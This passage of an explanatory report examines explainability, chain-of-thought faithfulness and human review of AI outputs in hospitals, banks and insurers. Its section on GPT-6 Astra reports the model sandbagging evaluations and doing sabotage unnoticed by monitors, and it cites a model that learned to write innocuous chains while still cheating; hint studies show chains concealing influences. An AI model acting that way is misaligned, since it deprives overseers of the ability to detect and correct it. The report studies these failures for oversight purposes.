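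The attribution is still useful to Daniel because it shows him which entry to dispute first. It would be less useful if the error were an omission. Joan has missed several payments to a lender that doesn't report to any agency, and she rarely uses her card. The model gives her 4 percent, and both attributions are zero. As with Ana's missing admissions, nothing on the screen would prompt the officer to ask about other lenders.

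An attribution also depends on the comparison. If the bank compares Daniel with an applicant who uses most of his card limit but has never missed a payment, the difference is 12 points, all of which is attributed to missed payments. Both calculations are correct, but someone who sees only "+9" or "+12" may not realise that the number depends on the comparison chosen.

Another common method, LIME, alters the inputs many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that imitates the model for cases close to the one being explained. With images, it hides different parts of the picture to find which ones most affect the output. Software can then highlight those parts with a coloured overlay called a heat map.

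A heat map can show that a model relied on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray. It is much less informative when the highlighted region is plausible. If it highlights a patch of lung, a radiologist learns which area influenced the model's score, but not whether the model responded to the shape of a tumour or the edge of an old scar.

Hildt describes a study in which Hamza Ahmed Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans. All three were right more than 82 percent of the time. LIME, a tool that explains a model by approximating it, highlighted some of the same brain regions for all three, but also some that differed. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME may have approximated them poorly, and a neurologist looking at one network's heat map would have no way to tell which.

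*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) criticises both methods on similar grounds, citing a 2021 paper by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam. Attributions rank the inputs that most influenced a prediction, but they do not show what the model has learned about those inputs. People may then assume that the model reasons as a doctor would, and trust it when it has taken a shortcut. In the pneumonia case, an accurate attribution would have listed asthma as lowering the risk of death. That would have alarmed some doctors, but a busy one might have found it reassuring.

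### Chains of thought

A language model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer, looks like a much fuller explanation. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model will typically write that the long side is 13 and that the three sides add up to 30. The model produces each word partly from the words before it, so the chain can be part of the computation, like sums on scrap paper. But it can also be a plausible account of an answer the model reached in a different way.

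Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful chain. Each step should make a difference to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, the chain should include every important cause, and the steps should be sound. (They relax the last condition, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.)

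The triangle example shows two ways a chain of reasoning can fail. If the question includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may answer 32 without mentioning that it took the number from that line. Or it may write that the long side is 16, use 13 in the next line without explaining the change, and arrive at 30, which is correct but doesn't follow from the steps it wrote.

Researchers have sometimes been able to compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59, part of its computation worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches are likely to persist, because a language model computes many things in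 parallel while a written explanation can follow only one line of reasoning. They concede that most of the evidence comes from smaller models.

Many developers still treat a model's chain of thought as a reliable account of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and had a language model, GPT-4o, classify how each used it. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the chain reflecting the model's real computation. This was true of 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 papers in law and finance. These samples are small, although the team checked by hand that the papers belonged to those fields.

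### Tests with planted hints

The easiest way to test a chain of thought is to plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. Young attributed that answer to a Stanford professor in one hint, to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation in another, and to unauthorised access to the answer key in a third. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested.

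That happened 10,276 times in 41,832 runs. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7 percent did, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better.

How often chains acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4 percent of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9 percent and the supposed earlier answer in 35.5 percent. The two lower rates are a concern for hospitals and banks. Many patient records, for example, contain a senior colleague's opinion or an earlier conclusion that somebody has copied forward.

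The exact percentages are uncertain. A second scoring method, which combined a keyword search with the votes of three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 percent. Young did not check either method against human judgements. He also notes that his hints were more explicit than those in the earlier study whose design he followed, which may have made chains more likely to mention them.

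Young also compared the chain with the final answer, which is often all that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of chains mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the chain. Either way, a doctor who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

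Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests like this do not distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones. Any short text about a large computation has to leave things out. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. When they let models write more, the share of chains that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings. They argue that failing to mention the hint doesn't prove a chain unfaithful, but they do not claim that all chains are faithful.

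An incomplete chain of reasoning probably shouldn't be called "unfaithful", but it can still defeat oversight. If a loan memo rests partly on a branch manager's remark that the client is "a friend of the bank", the credit committee needs to know that, and it matters little whether the remark was left out dishonestly or just to keep the memo short.

A clean chain of reasoning, meaning one that mentions no improper influence, is less reassuring the more often tainted answers come with one. Suppose that an improper influence determines 100 of every 1,000 answers, and that the chain mentions it in 70 of those 100 cases and never mentions one that played no part. Then 930 answers have clean chains, and 30 of them are tainted. A reviewer who reads a chain and finds it clean therefore faces a risk of about 3 percent, down from 10 percent. If she sees only the final answers, and these mention the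 influence in 29 of the 100 cases, then 71 of the 971 answers that don't mention it are tainted, or about 7 percent. The full chain is therefore worth reading when available, though a 3 percent risk may still be too high for a decision that could kill someone. A chain that does mention an improper influence is much stronger evidence, because it gives the reviewer something definite to investigate.

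Similar failures occur in less artificial tests, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports tests on standard questions with nothing added. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends it differently each time, for example by answering yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?" Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did better than others but were still not perfect.

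### Tests on medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When they added a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74 to 85 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but still chose the wrong option 80 percent of the time.

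In another experiment, the researchers asked each model to quote the part of the question that supported each step in its reasoning. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that many of the steps did not affect it. They may be right, but exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A good doctor may use all of them and still often get the right answer when one is hidden. The hint results are better evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

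Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger test, with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They changed a clinical detail, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness, and checked whether the chain mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. In 72.9 percent of cases, neither happened. For example, when they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

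The headline figure needs careful interpretation. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so in most cases the answer did not need to change. The chains did not mention the new detail, but a sensible explanation can leave out a detail that makes no difference. Two other results are stronger evidence against the chains. Accuracy stayed about the same when the model continued from a corrupted chain and when it answered with no chain at all, so the models do not seem to have needed the steps they wrote for these questions.

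Most of these models are far smaller than those hospitals can now buy. Xu and colleagues could not see the reasoning chains of the three commercial models in the study, so the 72.9 percent comes from the other 11. Barez and colleagues suggest that chains may be more faithful on harder problems, where a model needs the written steps to reach the answer. Multiple-choice exam questions are a poor test of that. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that compared a model's internal computation with its written reasoning.

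### A better model that is harder to monitor

A model's chain of thought can become less useful for detecting misbehaviour even as the model improves. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its most capable widely deployed model. The accompanying *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting safety limits and staying within its authorised scope. It also reports a decrease in monitorability, meaning how well someone who reads the model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. According to the overview, Astra could control the content of its chain more than Sol could, and its chains were less likely to contain incriminating information. The news site The Stack quotes the accompanying model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

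OpenAI's tests were mostly adversarial. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text. These findings do not show that Astra misleads doctors or loan officers in normal work, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it misbehaves less than Sol. Still, the company concluded that it needs ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

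Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers" in Astra, a design that can do more of its computing between one written word and the next. They feared that competitors would take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

The immediate problem for a hospital or a bank is that its supplier can replace the model. Suppose a bank approves a system partly because its credit officers can read the reasoning chain behind each memo. A year later, the supplier switches to a version that makes fewer mistakes but writes less informative chains. Nobody has an obvious reason to complain, because every performance figure has improved, but the bank has lost part of a check it relied on. Training a model to write reassuring chains would make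 matters worse. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model rewarded for chains that passed a monitor learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat.

### What an organisation can check now

An organisation can oversee most of what an output rests on even if the computation remains opaque. It can trace the important inputs to their source, using attributions to decide which to check first, and separately consider what the record would look like if something were missing. It can test the system on the organisation's own past cases and equipment, and again after each update. Someone also has to decide which actions an output can support, since explaining a default score does not establish that 12 percent is the right threshold for refusing a loan.

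A hospital can test whether a model's written explanations reveal what influenced its answers. It could take 50 old cases in which the diagnosis is certain, add a note that a consultant suspects something else, and count how often the answer changes and how often the explanation mentions the note. This requires no access to the model's internals. If the explanations rarely mention the note, staff cannot rely on them to reveal such influences. Frequent mentions would be weaker evidence that the explanations are reliable, because they might still omit influences that nobody thought to test.

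An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful to how the model reached its output. Suppose a language model recommends urgent treatment and writes that the patient's potassium is dangerously high. The doctor confirms this from the laboratory result and knows that such a level needs treatment. She can now justify the treatment herself, without knowing what produced the recommendation. This weakens the premise that an opaque output gives no access to reasons. But a lender that has to tell an applicant why it refused her must give the actual reason for the refusal, so a plausible one is not enough.

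A doctor who checks an AI system's explanation confirms only what it mentions. It may leave out a fact that should have changed her mind, such as a note that the blood sample was damaged in transit and gave a false reading, so she also has to look at the patient and the record. If she has no time for that, the explanation adds little to the case for treatment, which then depends on how well the system was tested beforehand and whether its input data are correct.

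## Automation bias: what reviewers do when the machine is wrong

Organisations often guard against wrong AI outputs by having a person, such as a doctor, a credit officer or a clerk, review them. The protection this gives depends on how many wrong outputs the reviewer notices, which researchers have measured by deliberately showing people wrong outputs.

### Bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the system recommended it, as when a doctor prescribes an unsuitable drug. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark.

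Following a tool that turns out to be wrong is not always bias. Suppose a tool is right in 98 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone is right in 80. Her trust in the tool is reasonable, because if she always follows it she makes 2 mistakes instead of 20. But she also catches none of the tool's mistakes, so a hospital would be wrong to treat her signature as a second safeguard.

A reviewer's trust in an AI tool becomes automation bias when she disregards evidence that would have changed her mind without the tool's suggestion. To show this bias, researchers need to know how reviewers would answer without the tool. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in breast imaging, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake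 alone.

Relying on AI can improve screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings did not become more common. Because the trial measured readers and software together, finding out what readers do when the software is wrong takes a different kind of experiment.

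### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) reports the best-known experiment of that kind. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide the next step. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

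| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had only five members, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The trade site Diagnostic Imaging adds that the study had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. The fall from 82.3 to 45.5 percent therefore reflects both the help readers got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

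Sánchez accepts the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often they follow it in practice. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. These differences could distort the result in either direction, because radiologists may take more care with a real patient but also have more reason to stop checking software that is almost always right.

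A smaller study tested errors of omission and did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that, on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cases less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic. Still, with AI, the readers typically missed about 61 percent of the cancers that it had missed, more than the half assumed in the imaginary screening programme described earlier.

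Experience may protect people more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The study had too few readers to overturn the mammography result, but it does mean that a hospital should test how its own senior staff respond to AI errors before assuming that they are either immune or easily misled.

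### Explanations and training

Reviewers might notice when an output is based on something irrelevant if they could see what it is based on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas on the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

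Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. Adding heat maps to the biased model appeared to improve accuracy by 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or not at all.

Some of these heat maps showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a map that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is not a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. This is hard because a highlight over a rib also covers the lung behind it.

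Explanations did not help much in other studies either. In an experiment included in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further gain was not significant. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a misleading answer from a language model did no better after they saw its chain of thought. That estimate is extremely imprecise, but it fits the earlier evidence that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced the answer.

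Training did not prevent automation bias in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

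Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result cannot show that the course was useless; untrained physicians might have done worse. General warnings may also fall short, because they don't identify which outputs to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

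### People who ignore good advice

Reviewers can also err by rejecting correct outputs, a tendency that five radiology societies call "algorithmic aversion" in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. Even in the mammography experiment, readers shown the correct category chose another about one time in five. The emergency dispatchers described earlier did not improve significantly when they received cardiac arrest alerts that were better than their own judgement.

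*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in a trial with 50 US physicians. By Sánchez's account, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but tested neither explanation.

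Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) question whether people defer to machines more than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whichever adviser it came from. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The third, with civil servants, did not reproduce this effect. It took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert.

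These findings are compatible with the mammography results, because people can defer too much to an algorithm even if they defer to it no more than they would to a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, which supports this reading. If so, adding a second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's conclusion will not solve the problem, because the second may defer to the first.

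### The arithmetic of a human check

The number of wrong outputs that get past a reviewer is a simple product:

errors that get through = cases × the model's error rate × the share of its errors that the reviewer misses

Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft 2,000 loan memos a month, and 3 percent, or 60 memos, contain an error serious enough to change the lending decision. If credit officers miss the error in 40 percent of those, they approve 24 flawed memos a month.

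A better model may help less than expected, because officers who rarely find a mistake may grow less careful. If a new version makes serious errors in only 1 percent of memos, but officers miss 80 percent of them, the number that reach a decision falls from 24 to 16. That is a reduction of one third, even though the model makes two thirds fewer serious errors.

The share of errors that reviewers miss is difficult to estimate from their ordinary performance. If software suggests the wrong category for 50 of 1,000 mammograms, a very experienced radiologist who behaves like those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues would correctly rate 82.3 percent of the 950 mammograms with correct suggestions and 45.5 percent of the 50 with wrong ones. Her overall accuracy would be 80.5 percent.

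A manager who knows only that overall figure might assume that the reader gives a wrong rating 19.5 percent of the time, even when the software is wrong. On that assumption, about 10 of the 50 wrong suggestions would end in a wrong rating. In the experiment, the error rate for wrong suggestions was 54.5 percent, which would mean about 27 wrong ratings. For an inexperienced reader, the same calculation gives about 12 wrong ratings using the overall error rate and about 40 using the rate for wrong suggestions.

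The manager's calculation fails because it treats the radiologist's errors as independent of the software's. A radiologist who sees the software's suggestion before she judges is wrong much more often when the suggestion is wrong, which is when the hospital most needs her to be right. Her overall accuracy hardly shows this, because the software is usually right.

A hospital cannot learn its own reviewers' error rate from this experiment, and a wrong BI-RADS category is not the same as a missed cancer. But any organisation that relies on human approval needs to estimate how often its reviewers catch the model's mistakes, and it cannot do that by counting approvals. This applies to insurers whose doctors approve denials in bulk and to militaries whose operators trust targeting software.

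### A false diabetes record in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reconstructed the case from the patient's account and his medical records. At a routine blood test the day after he received the invitation, a nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis. Looking through his notes together, they found a summary marked as the work of "Annie AI", an Anima Health tool that drafts summaries of incoming documents for family doctors' practices.

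The patient had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary did not mention it. It recorded chest pain and breathlessness, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and type 2 diabetes, with a list of medicines and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

An NHS representative, Dr Matthew Noble, called the incident "a one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, a member of staff who prepares documents for patients' records, had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original draft. Noble stressed that a human must review every document before the practice files it. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

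According to Noble, the reviewer did not believe the draft, so this was not automation bias. A human check can therefore fail even when the reviewer recognises the error, and the share of errors that get through has to include those let through by a slip as well as those let through by misplaced trust. A summariser who had approved the draft without reading it would have left much the same record, so a practice could not tell from the record alone which failure had occurred.

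The practice could have foreseen both mistakes. Language models are known to invent details, which is largely why review is required, and people who are interrupted often lose their place. The reviewer caught the false diagnoses, but the rejected draft could still enter the record, and no later safeguard stopped it before the invitation went out, which was presumably based on the false diagnosis. The nurse found the error only because the patient already had an appointment and the nurse thought to ask.

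Correcting this man's record would not prevent the next summariser from saving the wrong version. How often the harm would recur is less certain because the practice has not published the relevant numbers. Suppose a practice processes 1,000 AI-drafted documents a month, 1 percent of the drafts contain a false diagnosis, and staff accidentally file 5 percent of those false drafts. A false diagnosis would then enter a patient's record about six times a year, and a practice that had discovered only one could sincerely call it a one-off.

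Another competent summariser would probably make the same slip sooner or later. An NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. The failure looks structural, although a single known case is weaker evidence than the repeated Therac-25 overdoses. The practice could support its description by publishing how many AI drafts staff reviewed and how many serious errors a later audit found in the filed versions.

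Errors in other NHS records also make the description "one-off" harder to accept. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that AI scribes, which write up consultations, were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong and that patients often noticed first. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient who was told of nerve damage because a scribe had dropped "null" from "null demyelination". These tools are different from Annie, so their errors can't be used to estimate its error rate, but they depend on the same kind of human review.

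UK rules rely heavily on that review. Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, a low-risk category that also covers bandages and examination lights. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this class before it enters a record. According to the newsletter rationals, regulators' guidance from July 2026 leaves voice software outside medical device rules if it only transcribes, summarises or suggests codes for a clinician to review.

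Other safeguards would not depend on a summariser's concentration. The software could block the filing of an original draft once someone has started to edit it. It could also check the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals, which would have stopped a letter from "Health City".

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's output makes that judgement independently, but the evidence that this leads to better final decisions is mixed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared judging first with seeing the AI's analysis first, using 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who judged first scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did better than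 physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75 percent. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

The researchers did not plant errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians. Physicians who saw the AI's advice early were therefore seeing mostly good advice, so the trial doesn't show which order is better for catching bad advice. Recording a first answer did have an advantage, because it made it possible to count the cases in which the AI made a physician's answer worse. Among physicians who judged first, scores on final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

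Physicians can also influence the AI. When they gave it their own answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two separate opinions has to keep the physician's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the physician.

The evidence is stronger for warnings about a particular output than for general warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language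 models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both measures together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light could also make matters worse if all three models make the same mistake and a wrong recommendation gets a green light.

The most direct way to measure what reviewers miss is to plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. If the bank's officers miss 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 28 to 54 percent. The experiments on radiologists and physicians show that planted errors can reveal a weakness, but they did not test whether planting them regularly makes reviewers more careful. The bank also needs to keep the test memos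 out of real lending decisions, since the London case shows how easily someone can file the wrong version.

The evidence for limiting caseloads is less direct. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, but none of these trials compared different caseloads, so they do not support any particular maximum. An organisation can at least check whether its reviewers have enough time. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent between 10 and 12 minutes on each case with the AI's help. At that pace, a reviewer can examine about 40 cases in an eight-hour day without a break. A reviewer given 200 cases of similar difficulty would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and would have to leave most of them waiting or approve them without examining them as thoroughly.

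## Approval without examination: automated denials in health insurance

A reviewer who has two minutes for a case that needs ten can still sign off on the automated output. Signing puts the output into effect, but she decides the case only if she works out the right answer herself. To do that, she needs the file, the time to read it, the competence to judge it and the power to refuse. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Whether a signature meets that requirement depends on what the doctor was able to do before signing.

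### Cigna's batch denials

In autumn 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. It stated in a letter signed by one of its medical directors, Dr Cheryl Dopke, that the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the refusal with The Capitol Forum and in 2023 described the system behind it, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis).

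Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. Software checked each claim against the list. If the diagnosis was not listed for that procedure, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed denials in batches without opening any patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

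The evidence comes from internal records and former employees, most of them anonymous. Dr Alan Muney, who developed the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain how they examined them. It pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they deny payment rather than care.

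Muney argues that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that making doctors read each one would add expense for no benefit. This may be true for some pairs of codes. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, also automatically blocks wrongly coded claims, though it does not reject payment on medical grounds in this way. But two codes do not show why a doctor ordered a test, and former Cigna doctors said the claims did not even include the patient's sex. If Cigna thought the codes were enough, it could have told patients that a payment rule had excluded their test and asked for any further reason to pay. Instead, it sent Van Terheyden a medical judgement signed by a doctor, although by Muney's account no doctor had made that judgement.

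Cost explains why nobody opened the files. Former executives said that the usual review of a denial, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. A proper review would have cost more than that, so the denials saved money only if nobody examined them.

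### How many cases a doctor can examine

The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from Cigna's documents, and an outsider cannot check how the company measured it. A separate calculation needs only the number of claims:

most time available per case = reviewers × working time ÷ cases

Dopke's scorecard showed 121,000 PxDx denials in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 a day over roughly 40 working days. If she had done nothing else for eight hours a day, she would have had at most 9.5 seconds for each denial. Two colleagues, with more than 80,000 and 63,000 denials, would have had about 14 and 18 seconds.

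A doctor must need at least a minute to open a file, find out why another doctor ordered a test and compare that with the policy. At one minute per claim, a doctor can examine 480 claims in an eight-hour day, so at least 84 percent of Dopke's claims must have gone unexamined. The company as a whole denied 300,000 claims in 40 days, or 7,500 a day.

| Time spent on each claim | Claims one doctor can handle in eight hours | Doctors needed for 7,500 a day |
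|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 24,000 | One, for two and a half hours |
| 1 minute | 480 | About 16 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | About 78 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | About 156 |

When reviewers receive more cases in a day than they can handle at the minimum time needed to examine each one, the excess cases go through unread. At PxDx volumes, this is true whether the minimum is one minute or ten. A manageable caseload doesn't show that the reviews were good, because a doctor with only 20 cases a day may also sign without reading.

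The PxDx doctors had nothing in front of them that could have contradicted the software, so automation bias is not needed to explain why they approved its denials. Training them to be more sceptical would not have helped unless Cigna also gave them the patients' files and time to read them.

The answers to all four test questions point to a structural failure. Cigna could foresee that a list of codes would be wrong for some patients, and it predicted "a negative customer experience" in its presentation on the nerve test. The doctor's signature could not catch those errors. Paying one patient's bill left the list unchanged, so the next patient with the same codes would get the same refusal. Several doctors in the same post were signing tens of thousands of denials, while the company sent them monthly scorecards showing how many they had cleared. The weakness was also known within the company,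 where some executives had wondered whether such fast denials were legal. A former official said that the legal department approved the idea. It is not known how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

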